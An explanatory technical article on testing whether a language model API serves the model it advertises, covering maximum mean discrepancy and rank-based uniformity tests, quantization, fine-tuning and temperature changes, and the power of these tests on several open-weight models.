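# Testing whether a language model API serves the model it claims: equality tests against a reference distribution and how providers might evade them

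## What an equality test compares

Most people who use a large language model pay a company to run it for them. They send prompts to this company, the provider, through its API (application programming interface) and get text back. One model as offered by one provider is called an endpoint. Buyers choose a model by name but cannot directly check that the endpoint serves that model. An equality test checks this indirectly. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, then works out whether the two collections could plausibly come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) named the problem and gave it the mathematical form that later work has largely kept.

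### Who serves a model, and what can change on the way

Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can sell access to these open-weight models, and many companies do. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to providers, grew from 78 providers to 131 in the year to November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). In the last full week of that November, open-weight models handled 78% of its traffic, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) put the share at 56% in August on a similar gateway run by Vercel.

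*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes how a request for DeepSeek V4 Flash goes to one of about twenty companies, each with its own optimisations and bugs. On OpenRouter's scoreboard for 7 September 2026, DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 90% on a set of hard science questions and 81% on a tool-use test. DigitalOcean's endpoint, nominally with the same weights, scored 75% and 58%. A gateway may also pick a new provider for every request, as Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, so an auditor has to fix the provider before testing.

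Providers make some of these changes to save money. One way is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4. Another is to answer with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B replacing Llama-3.1-405B, and *API-TAIL* (2026) adds older releases of the advertised model and smaller models from the same family. Cai and colleagues also consider that a provider might switch models to cope with heavy load, rerouting requests to whichever variant is available.

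Other changes have little to do with cost. A provider may fine-tune a model (train it further) after users find new ways around its refusals. It may also watermark the output, nudging word choice into a statistical pattern so that it can later recognise its own text. Sometimes nobody in charge intended the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions, two of them blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Other changes are configuration errors. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings (Kimi, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*). On his weblog in August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison attributed such problems to developers releasing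 open models as weights with loose instructions for running them on a single platform.

When Gao and colleagues audited nine providers in the summer of 2024, only two disclosed optimisations that alter the output.

The buyer sees text. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to a few candidate tokens, but an auditor cannot count on them. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that four of eleven services returned none, and Chauvin and colleagues got them from 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that they could reach. The two main equality tests therefore use only the text that the endpoint returns.

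### A model as a probability distribution

Ask a model the same question twice and it will often give two different answers. This is by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (128,256 of them for Llama 3), the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole completion y, given a prompt x, is the product of the steps:

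P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For an auditor, this conditional distribution is the model. If each completion has the same probability under two machines, a buyer cannot tell them apart from their text, whatever runs inside them. P denotes the reference distribution, which is the claimed model's distribution when the auditor runs it in a trusted way, and Q denotes the distribution served at the endpoint.

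Several things besides the weights go into P. One is temperature, a setting T that sharpens or flattens the choice of token. The network produces a raw score zᵢ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, they have about 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Providers may also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling (top-p and top-k sampling) or penalise repetition.

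The output distribution also depends on numerical precision. Research code often treats 32-bit numbers (fp32) as full precision, while providers commonly serve models in 16-bit formats (fp16, bf16), 8-bit ones (int8, fp8) or 4-bit ones such as nf4, and each rounding changes the scores slightly. The chat template matters too. It is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, often with a system prompt of standing instructions in front. A provider that gets the template wrong is in effect sending the model a different x.

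### A test on a single token

Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question and the answer is one token. The claimed model returns yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. The endpoint returns each with probability 0.5, but the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor sends the prompt to the endpoint 20 times and counts the yes and no answers.

The null hypothesis is the statement the auditor tries to refute, here that Q equals P. If it is true, about 14 of the 20 answers should be yes. Suppose only 9 are. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If only low counts are treated as extreme, this is the probability of 9 or fewer yeses, which is 0.017 by the binomial formula. The auditor fixes a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and flags the endpoint if the p-value falls below it. With 20 questions, this means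 flagging any endpoint that answers yes ten times or fewer.

The test will sometimes flag an honest endpoint by chance. The probability of this, 4.8% here, is the false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate. The power is the probability that the test flags an endpoint that does differ, and with 20 questions it is only 59%. Asking 50 questions and flagging at 29 yeses or fewer keeps the false-alarm rate at 4.8% and raises the power to 90%.

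A p-value of 0.017 is calculated by assuming that the provider is honest, so it does not mean there is a 1.7% chance that the provider is honest. A pass also does not show much on its own. If the endpoint had returned yes 12 times out of 20, the p-value would have been 0.23 and the auditor would have had no grounds to flag it, but exactly 12 yeses are about as likely from the altered endpoint (12%) as from the honest one (11%).

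Real audits are harder because the auditor seldom has the exact probabilities in P, and so must compare samples from P with samples from Q. The auditor also doesn't know how Q might differ from P.

### The equality hypothesis

Gao and colleagues state the general version as follows. Let π be a distribution over prompts, chosen by the auditor to match the task of interest, and let L be the maximum length of a completion in tokens. The null hypothesis is that for every prompt x and completion y

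π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x),

and the alternative is that the two sides differ somewhere. A good test holds the false-alarm rate at the chosen level and, within that limit, has as much power as possible against whatever Q turns out to be.

The factor π(x) limits the hypothesis to prompts the auditor might send, because both sides are zero wherever π(x) is zero. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) state a stronger null hypothesis, equality on all prompts. A rejection refutes this hypothesis too, since a difference on one prompt is enough, but a pass cannot confirm it because any audit sends a finite number of prompts.

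How far the choice of prompts can sway the verdict is clear from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which compares a 16-bit and a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model using a test of its own. On a prompt with widely varying answers, a single query gave the 4-bit copy away 42% of the time. On one with nearly fixed answers the figure was 6%, hardly above the 5% that the test allows for false alarms. Commercial endpoints show something similar. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested "shadow APIs", resellers of closed models that do not document where their answers come from. One reseller's Gemini-2.5-pro passed an equality test on competition mathematics and failed it on graduate science questions. (They ran dozens of such comparisons at the 5% level, so a lone rejection could be luck.)

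The same restriction applies to decoding settings and completion length. A provider that ignores the requested temperature and always samples at 1 will pass an audit at temperature 1 but may well fail one at 0.5. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten answers during busy hours by raising the probability of the token that ends a response. This would leave the opening tokens unchanged, so an audit of short completions would not detect it.

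Counting how often each outcome occurs works for yes-or-no answers but not for longer text. With 25 prompts and 50-token completions from Llama 3's vocabulary, there are more than 10²⁵⁶ possible prompt-completion pairs, so an auditor with a few hundred samples may never see the same completion twice. The two main tests therefore use simpler quantities. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test scores how similar pairs of completions are, and the rank-based uniformity test reduces each completion to a single number.

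### What equality is not

Fingerprinting is the technique most similar to equality testing, and people often confuse the two. A fingerprint identifies which known model produced a text. It is mainly used to catch people who copy a model and disguise the copy, so its designers want it to survive the same changes that an equality test is supposed to detect. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning, quantization and model merging as attacks that a fingerprint has to withstand. From text output alone, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) recognised 94% of further-trained descendants of Llama-3-8B and 88% of quantized ones.

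That strength is a defect for an auditor. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about chance. The same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, a fingerprinting tool named LLMmap matched the endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash to that model at all three resellers. Yet those endpoints scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's own API, and the equality test rejected all three on both sets of harmful requests that the researchers tried. Whatever the cause, identifying the model was too coarse a test to detect the difference.

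Benchmarks measure whether an endpoint performs as well as it should. Many buyers care about little else, and benchmarks ignore differences that do no harm. But a benchmark score is an average, so it can stay the same while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", answers that compression turns from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On a set of school mathematics problems, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5% at both 16 and 8 bits, yet 12.4% of its answers flipped. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39) between the gap in two endpoints' coding scores and the statistical distance between their outputs, partly because a program can be wrong in many ways. Benchmarks also need tasks with checkable answers, which excludes most conversation and summarising.

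Comparing outputs word for word at temperature zero (greedy decoding) shows only whether the most likely tokens match. If the endpoint in the example had said yes with probability 0.55, it would have answered yes every time under greedy decoding, just like the claimed model. Over many tokens, however, greedy outputs do carry information about the size of a change. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the total variation distance between the two distributions, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.2 for the example's P and Q.

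The bigger problem with exact matching is false alarms. An endpoint serving the claimed model can fail the test even when compared with its own earlier output. Chauvin and colleagues explain that even the raw scores vary between identical requests, because the server batches each request with other people's and may run identical requests on different kinds of chip. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny variation can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may differ.

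### Where the reference comes from

So far we have assumed a trusted P. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download and run the weights, and so draw unlimited samples and see all the probabilities. A rejection then means that the endpoint does not behave like the published weights *as this auditor ran them*, with a particular precision, template and set of sampling rules. For example, *API-TAIL* mentions a model developer whose own endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. An auditor who compared that endpoint with the bare weights could wrongly accuse the developer of not serving its own model. Gao and colleagues partly allowed for such differences by accepting either of two references, full precision and fp16.

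When the model is too big to run or its weights are secret, the tester can use a trusted host as the reference instead. Zhang and colleagues had to do this for GPT-5 and Gemini, and took the developers' official APIs as P. A rejection then shows that the two services differ. Blaming one of them requires trusting the other, and even then the test doesn't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed equality test as evidence of divergence, and claim evidence of substitution only where a fingerprint also points to a specific different model.

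An auditor can also compare an endpoint with its own earlier outputs. This works for closed models and doesn't require trusting anyone, but it detects only change, so a provider that has served a 4-bit model from the start will always pass. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, using log probabilities, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might have expected to be the most stable. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes; two never replied and two declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison using only the returned text.

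The source of the reference also limits the choice of test. The MMD test needs only text samples from the reference, which can come from a local copy, another company's endpoint or last month's answers. The rank-based test scores each answer with the reference model's token probabilities, which in practice requires having the weights.

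## The maximum mean discrepancy test

In the yes-or-no example the auditor could count answers, but with longer text the auditor first has to decide what to count. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test turns each completion into a list of numbers, called its features. One feature might be the number of times the word "the" occurs, and another might be 1 if the fifth token is a comma and 0 otherwise. The auditor averages each feature separately over the reference completions and the endpoint's completions, then measures the distance between the two lists of averages. If P and Q are the same, the averages differ only by chance.

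In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed the theory of the maximum mean discrepancy test for data of any kind and tried the test on problems from neuroscience, bioinformatics and database matching. Gao and colleagues applied it to text from language models.

### From average features to a distance

Let f be any function that scores each completion. If P and Q are the same, the mean score is the same under both, so if the means differ, so do P and Q. Gretton and colleagues define the maximum mean discrepancy as the largest difference in mean score that any permitted f can produce.

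There has to be some limit on f, because doubling every score would double the difference. Let φ(y) be the list of features of completion y, and permit only scores of the form f(y) = w · φ(y), a weighted sum of the features in which the list of weights w has length at most 1. The average score under P is then w · μ(P), where μ(P) is the list of average features under P. The difference between the two averages is w · (μ(P) − μ(Q)). This is largest when w points in the same direction as μ(P) − μ(Q), and it then equals the length of that difference. Squaring it gives the form that Gao and colleagues use:

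MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖²

In the one-token example, let φ(yes) = (1, 0) and φ(no) = (0, 1). The average features are the probabilities, (0.7, 0.3) for the claimed model and (0.5, 0.5) for the endpoint. They differ by (0.2, −0.2), so the MMD is 0.2² + (−0.2)² = 0.08.

Real lists of features can be enormous. One feature for each Llama 3 token at each of 50 positions already makes 6.4 million. But the auditor never has to write them down. Multiplying out the square gives

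‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖² = μ(P) · μ(P) + μ(Q) · μ(Q) − 2 μ(P) · μ(Q),

and each of these products is an average over pairs of completions. Let k(y, y′) = φ(y) · φ(y′). This function is the kernel, and it scores how similar two completions are. If k̄(P, Q) stands for the average of k when one completion comes from P and the other independently from Q, then

MMD(P, Q) = k̄(P, P) + k̄(Q, Q) − 2 k̄(P, Q).

In the example, k is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the claimed model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.50 for two answers from the endpoint, and also for one answer from each source. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08, as before. So the MMD measures how much more completions resemble others from their own source than those from the other source. An auditor can work it out with only a rule for comparing two texts.

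### Estimating the distance from samples

The auditor collects N prompt-completion pairs z = (x, y) from the reference and N from the endpoint, drawing the prompts at random from π. Gao and colleagues' estimate of the MMD is

(A + B) / (N(N − 1)) − 2C / N².

A is the sum of k(z, z′) over all ordered pairs of different items in the reference sample, B is the same sum for the endpoint's sample, and C is the sum over all N² pairs with one item from each sample.

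A and B exclude comparisons of an item with itself. Gao and colleagues' formula shows this only implicitly, through the divisor N(N − 1), but Gretton and colleagues derive the estimator this way. Every completion matches itself perfectly, so including self-comparisons would make each sample look more uniform than it is. In the one-token example, two samples of N answers from the same P would then appear to differ by 2 × (1 − 0.58)/N = 0.84/N on average. Without self-comparisons, the estimate for two such samples averages zero, so it is sometimes negative. It still varies by chance, by about as much as the bias that was removed.

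This determines how many answers the auditor needs. At N = 10, 0.84/N is 0.084, slightly more than the real difference of 0.08, so the auditor can't distinguish the endpoint's difference from chance. At N = 100, it is 0.0084, and the real difference is easy to detect. With about 40 answers from each side, the auditor has an even chance of flagging the endpoint at the 5% level. The counting test in the previous section did better with 20 questions because the auditor knew P exactly and treated only low counts as extreme.

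An audit uses many prompts, and there is little sense in comparing an answer about banking with an answer about horror films. Gao and colleagues therefore use kernels of the form

k(z, z′) = 1{x = x′} × k̃(y, y′).

The factor 1{x = x′} is 1 if the two prompts are the same and 0 otherwise, and k̃ compares the completions. This factor makes the MMD add up the differences found on each prompt separately. Without it, an endpoint that swapped its answers to two equally likely prompts would have the same average features as one serving the claimed model and would pass. Gao and colleagues write the total as the average over prompts. Strictly, each prompt carries the weight π(x)², the probability that two independent draws both land on it, so with 25 equally likely prompts the total is one twenty-fifth of the average. This constant doesn't change the test's result because it scales the threshold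 by the same amount.

### From the distance to a p-value

An estimate of 0.01 means nothing until the auditor knows what an honest endpoint would produce. There are two ways to find out.

One way to get a p-value is by simulation. The auditor draws two samples of N completions from P, calculates the MMD between them, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated MMDs at least as large as the one from the real audit. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions for most of their experiments. With 250 completions per sample, this takes half a million completions, so they drew repeatedly from a store of 15,000 completions per prompt instead of generating new ones. The simulated MMDs depend only on P, so the auditor can reuse them for every endpoint tested with the same prompts and the same N.

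The other way is permutation, which needs no further samples. The auditor pools the two samples, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N, and calculates the MMD between the groups each time. If P and Q are the same, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, and the MMD of the true split should be typical of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as that of the true split. The worked example in the Python package that Gao and colleagues released uses this method with 100 random splits. Permutation is the practical choice when the reference is another company's endpoint or last month's answers, because fresh samples are expensive or impossible to get.

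Permutation can reduce power somewhat, but power stayed similar when Gao and colleagues repeated their main experiments with it on two models. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shuffle only among answers to the same prompt, which keeps the number of answers per prompt equal on both sides. This suits an audit with a fixed number of queries per prompt.

Gretton and colleagues also give a formula for a threshold that requires no resampling and is valid for any P. Because it must hold for every P, the threshold is extremely conservative. In the one-token example, an MMD of 0.08 would not cross it until N was close to 300.

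### Three kernels

So far k̃ could be any measure of similarity. For example, if the only feature is whether a completion passes an automatic check, the test compares only success rates, as a benchmark does. Gao and colleagues focus on three kernels that compare the text itself.

The one-hot kernel, used in the one-token example, gives 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. It has one feature for every possible completion, and for each prompt x its MMD is the sum of (P(y | x) − Q(y | x))² over all completions y.

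The all-substrings kernel takes every string of tokens s, multiplies the number of times s occurs in y by the number of times it occurs in y′, and adds up the products. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which the two completions have the same token:

k̃(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here i runs from 1 to the maximum length L. Padding tokens extend shorter completions to length L, so differences in length also affect the score. Dividing by L, as is usual, gives identical completions a score of 1.

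If each word is one token, "the cat sat" and "the cat slept" score 0 under the one-hot kernel and 2/3 under the Hamming kernel. Adding "yes" to the front of "the cat sat" shifts every word by one place, so the Hamming kernel matches none of them with the original. The all-substrings kernel still matches all six substrings of the original.

The Hamming kernel looks like the weakest of the three in theory, because it is the only one that is not universal. With a universal kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are the same, so a test with enough samples will detect any difference. This guarantee helps little with a few hundred samples of long text. Suppose the claimed model has a million equally likely completions for a prompt, and the endpoint has a million entirely different ones, also equally likely. These distributions differ as much as any two can, yet their one-hot MMD is only 0.000002.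 An auditor who draws ten completions from each will almost certainly get twenty different texts. The same would happen if the endpoint served the claimed model, so the auditor can't distinguish the two cases with the one-hot kernel.

No kernel can remove this difficulty in general. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size against every possible alternative. Suppose Q chooses with equal probability among m² items drawn from any distribution P. More than 60% of the time, m draws from Q will contain no repeats, and they are then equivalent to m draws from P. For samples of 250, 62,500 items are enough. Choosing a kernel therefore requires guessing how altered endpoints are likely to differ.

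Using the Hamming kernel assumes that the change will shift how often particular tokens appear at particular positions. Two different completions usually still share some tokens, so nearly every pair contributes information. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, but it did much worse. They defined similarity as e to the power of minus the distance, which gives two texts twenty edits apart a similarity of about two billionths, so this kernel is nearly as strict as the one-hot kernel.

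### What the Hamming kernel cannot detect

Under the Hamming kernel, each feature records whether a given token v stands at a given position i. Its average is the probability of that token at that position. For a single prompt, and after division by L, the MMD is therefore

(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P(yᵢ = v | x) − Q(yᵢ = v | x))².

This is the average of the one-hot MMDs computed separately at each position. It doesn't measure dependence between tokens at different positions.

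Suppose the claimed model answers "aa" or "bb", each half the time, and the endpoint answers "ab" or "ba", each half the time. Under both, each of the two tokens is equally likely to be a or b. The Hamming MMD is therefore exactly zero, although the two never give the same answer, and more samples would not help the test detect the difference. The one-hot MMD between them is 1.

In a more realistic example, the claimed model names a city and its country, answering "Paris France" half the time and "Rome Italy" the other half, while the endpoint returns "Paris Italy" and "Rome France", each half the time. The Hamming test would pass the endpoint even though all its answers are wrong. Gao and colleagues prove this limitation and accept it because the changes that providers commonly make do shift the frequencies at individual positions. Rounding the weights, for example, changes the probability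 of the first token, and there is no reason to expect errors at later positions to cancel out. A provider that knew the kernel might still evade the test by deliberately matching those frequencies.

### Simulated audits of known changes

Measuring the test's power requires endpoints whose changes are known. Gao and colleagues created such endpoints in 2024, using models that have since been superseded. They used each model at 32-bit precision as the reference and compared it with versions at 16 bits (fp16), 8 bits (int8) and 4 bits (nf4), and with a watermarked version.

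Each simulated audit used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. Completions were at most 50 tokens long, sampled at temperature 1. The auditor drew 250 completions from the API and 250 from the reference distribution, an average of 10 per prompt from each. Gao and colleagues ran 100 audits for each comparison at the 5% significance level, and repeated this with ten different sets of prompts. Across five Llama and Mistral models, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% over the four kinds of change.

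The one-hot kernel failed, as expected from the argument about duplicates. For Llama-3 8B, its power was 0.04 against the watermark, 0.05 against nf4 and 0.04 against int8, where the Hamming kernel reached 1.00, 0.93 and 0.79. But on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the one-hot kernel detected nf4 77% of the time. Code leaves less freedom than prose, so exact duplicates are more likely. They also become less likely as samples get longer. When Gao and colleagues held the number of samples at 250 and varied the length, two classical tests based on exact matches gained slightly in power between one token and five, then lost most of it. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of their power, though the all-substrings kernel was so slow that they had to cut its simulations from 100 to 20.

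The Hamming test's power varies greatly between models, which the median doesn't show. The table gives its power for eight models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, along with the rate of false alarms when the 32-bit model was compared with itself.

| Model | Watermark | nf4 | int8 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
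| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

An endpoint serving Llama-3 70B at 8 bits would fail every audit, but one serving Llama-3.1 8B at 8 bits would fail only 8% of the time, barely more often than an honest endpoint. The test would miss 4-bit storage, the harshest compression in the study, in 88% of audits of Gemma-2 9B. Where detection rates are low, the compression may hardly have changed the model's distribution, or it may have changed it in ways that the Hamming kernel ignores. An auditor can't tell which from the power figures alone, so they should run the simulation for the model in question before taking any reassurance from a pass.

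The test's power depends nearly as much on the prompts as on the model. For Llama-3 8B at int8, power was 1.00 when all the prompts were in French or all in Spanish, 0.27 in German, 0.24 in Russian and 0.11 in English. Gao and colleagues did not find that open-ended tasks were harder to test than constrained ones.

The Hamming test was consistently weak at detecting fp16. Its power started much lower than it did for the other changes and rose slowly as Gao and colleagues increased the samples to 100 per prompt, while other tests could reach full power. They conclude that 16-bit and 32-bit outputs differ in ways that the Hamming kernel hardly captures.

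Some of that gap may arise because they drew their samples with replacement from stored completions, 15,000 per prompt at fp32 and 5,000 at fp16. A hundred draws for one prompt make 4,950 pairs. At fp16, each pair has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the same stored completion drawn twice, so a sample of that size contains about one such repeat per prompt. The fp32 and fp16 stores share no items, so a test that counts exact matches will find extra duplicates within the samples but not between them, even if the two formats have identical distributions. Repeating the test on freshly generated text would settle whether this contributes to the gap. The answer matters little to an auditor who accepts fp16 as an honest way to serve the model, as Gao and colleagues did when they audited 31 commercial endpoints.

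### Fine-tuning and temperature

The Hamming test can detect even light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, using a low learning rate so that each step changed the weights only slightly. After one pass through the examples, or 42 steps, the test flagged the new version more than half the time. One training set was Wikipedia text like that in the test prompts, and the other was computer code. The test detected the training on code too, even though it used only Wikipedia continuations. So an auditor does not have to guess what a provider trained the model on, at least when the training adjusts all the weights, as it did here.

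A wrong temperature is even easier to detect. With the reference at temperature 1, the test flagged Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B every time at both 0.5 and 1.5. It flagged Mistral every time at 0.5 and 97% of the time at 1.5. The weights in these cases were exactly the ones advertised. The test is far more sensitive to this ordinary configuration error than to 8-bit storage of Llama-3.1 8B.

### Characters instead of tokens

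All these figures come from comparing tokens. Commercial endpoints often return only text, and different models split text into tokens differently, so the auditor usually has to compare characters. Gao and colleagues converted the same 50-token completions into characters, padded each to 1,000 characters, and reran the test.

Power fell sharply for the smaller models. For Llama-3 8B, it fell from 0.79 to 0.30 against int8, from 0.93 to 0.38 against nf4 and from 1.00 to 0.62 against the watermark. Taking five times as many samples, 50 per prompt, raised it to 0.96, 1.00 and 1.00, respectively. For the 70B models, power against quantization stayed high, at 1.00 for Llama-3 and 0.99 for Llama-3.1 against int8, and 1.00 for both against nf4. But power against the watermark fell from 0.97 to 0.57 for Llama-3 70B and from 0.54 to 0.26 for Llama-3.1 70B.

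Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to the much larger number of possible texts. The Hamming kernel probably also contributes because it compares texts position by position. If one completion opens with "The" and another with "This", every later character shifts by one place, and the kernel compares unrelated letters. Comparing tokens instead of characters reduces the problem, since each of these words takes up one position.

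Replacing the whole model remained easy to detect even when the test compared characters. Gao and colleagues compared five reference models with others from a pool of 13, which included five closed models from OpenAI. The test had a power of 1.00 for every swap except those between members of the Llama family, and a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute for a provider to use. Power was only 0.53 when the reference was Llama-3.1 70B and the endpoint served Llama-3.1 8B, and 0.75 when the two were reversed. The distance between the two models is the same in both directions, but power differs because the threshold comes from simulating the reference, and one model's samples vary more by chance than the other's.

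The MMD also measures how different two models are, which a p-value does not. With 100 samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between all 13 models and found that models of the same family tended to be closer together than models of similar size. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) uses the same statistic to look for the model another was derived from, ranking the candidates from smallest to largest MMD. Such distances are comparable only if the prompts, kernel and maximum length are the same.

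### Later results, and shorter answers

Character-level Hamming MMD has become the standard comparison for newer methods, and Zhu and colleagues use it as the main baseline for their rank-based test. It still distinguishes whole models well. When Wang and colleagues ran it on 36 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, it rejected equality for all 630 pairs of different models and for none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. Partial substitution is much harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*'s 2026 experiments on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, an adapted version of the test had no power when a tenth of the answers came from another model and the threshold allowed for legitimate differences in configuration.

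Some newer methods avoid the problem of long text by using prompts with few possible answers. In Wang and colleagues' own test, the auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as different services for sending an email, and records which one it picks. The auditor collects 50 answers to each of 20 prompts, and each prompt typically has four to six possible outcomes. Many answers are therefore identical, and the one-hot kernel, which was nearly useless on Wikipedia text, also separated all 630 pairs.

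Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare the frequencies of the answers prompt by prompt. With five such prompts and 250 requests to the endpoint, they report high detection rates across 240 ordered pairs of 16 current models, including closed ones. In the four cases they priced, an audit costs between a third of a cent and five cents. But the test only measures how the endpoint picks from these lists, so a pass is only indirect evidence about other tasks, such as writing reports.

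These methods all use only samples from the reference. An auditor who has the weights can also calculate P(y | x) for any completion, and this extra information should help a test, or at least not make it worse. Gao and colleagues tried several classical tests that compare how often each completion occurs with how often P predicts it. The best of them beat their two-sample counterparts when N was below 1,000 but fell behind with larger samples. The tests used probabilities only for completions that the endpoint had returned, because the number of other possible completions is astronomical. Gao and colleagues suspect that this shortcut biased the results, and they left correcting it to later work.

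## The rank-based uniformity test

An auditor with the claimed model's weights can calculate how likely that model is to produce any given text. Zhu and colleagues based the rank-based uniformity test (RUT) on this. For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the endpoint and generates 100 more on a local copy of the model. The auditor then ranks all 101 by a score and records the rank of the endpoint's response. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, all 101 responses come from the same distribution, so the endpoint's response is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, its ranks should then be spread evenly. If they cluster, the auditor has evidence that the endpoint differs from the claimed model.

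### From responses to a p-value

The score is the log-rank. At each step of a response, the local model ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least likely next token. Let kᵢ be the place of the response's i-th token in that ordering and |y| the number of tokens in the response. The score is

f(y, x) = (1/|y|) Σᵢ log kᵢ.

A response that always uses the most likely token scores zero, because that token has rank 1 and log 1 = 0. If the five tokens of a response have ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0 + 0.69)/5 = 0.36. The logarithm limits how much one unlikely token can affect the score. If the third token had rank 1,000 instead of 3, the average rank would rise from 1.6 to 201, but the score would rise only to 1.52.

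Next, the auditor converts the endpoint's score into a percentile among the m local scores for the same prompt:

r = (a + U × b) / m

Here a is the number of local responses with a lower score, b is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. If 37 of 100 local responses score lower, 10 tie and U is 0.5, the percentile is (37 + 5)/100 = 0.42. Ties are common when a prompt allows little variation in the response. If the model always gives the same answer and the endpoint gives it too, all 100 local responses tie and the percentile equals U, so the auditor learns nothing from it.

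With n prompts there are n percentiles, and the Cramér–von Mises test measures how unevenly they are spread. Sort them from smallest to largest and write r₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th. The statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

The terms (2i − 1)/(2n) are where n percentiles would fall if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For four prompts, they are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are each only 0.025 away, so the statistic is about 0.023, close to its minimum of 0.021. Percentiles of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 give a statistic of about 0.78. The test flags an endpoint at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 0.46, so it would pass the first set and reject the second.

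Low percentiles mean the endpoint's wording is more predictable than the local model's, as it would be if the provider had lowered the temperature. High percentiles mean it is less predictable, which is typical of text from another model. The test is sensitive to both, and to percentiles clustered in the middle.

### Why the percentiles are uniform

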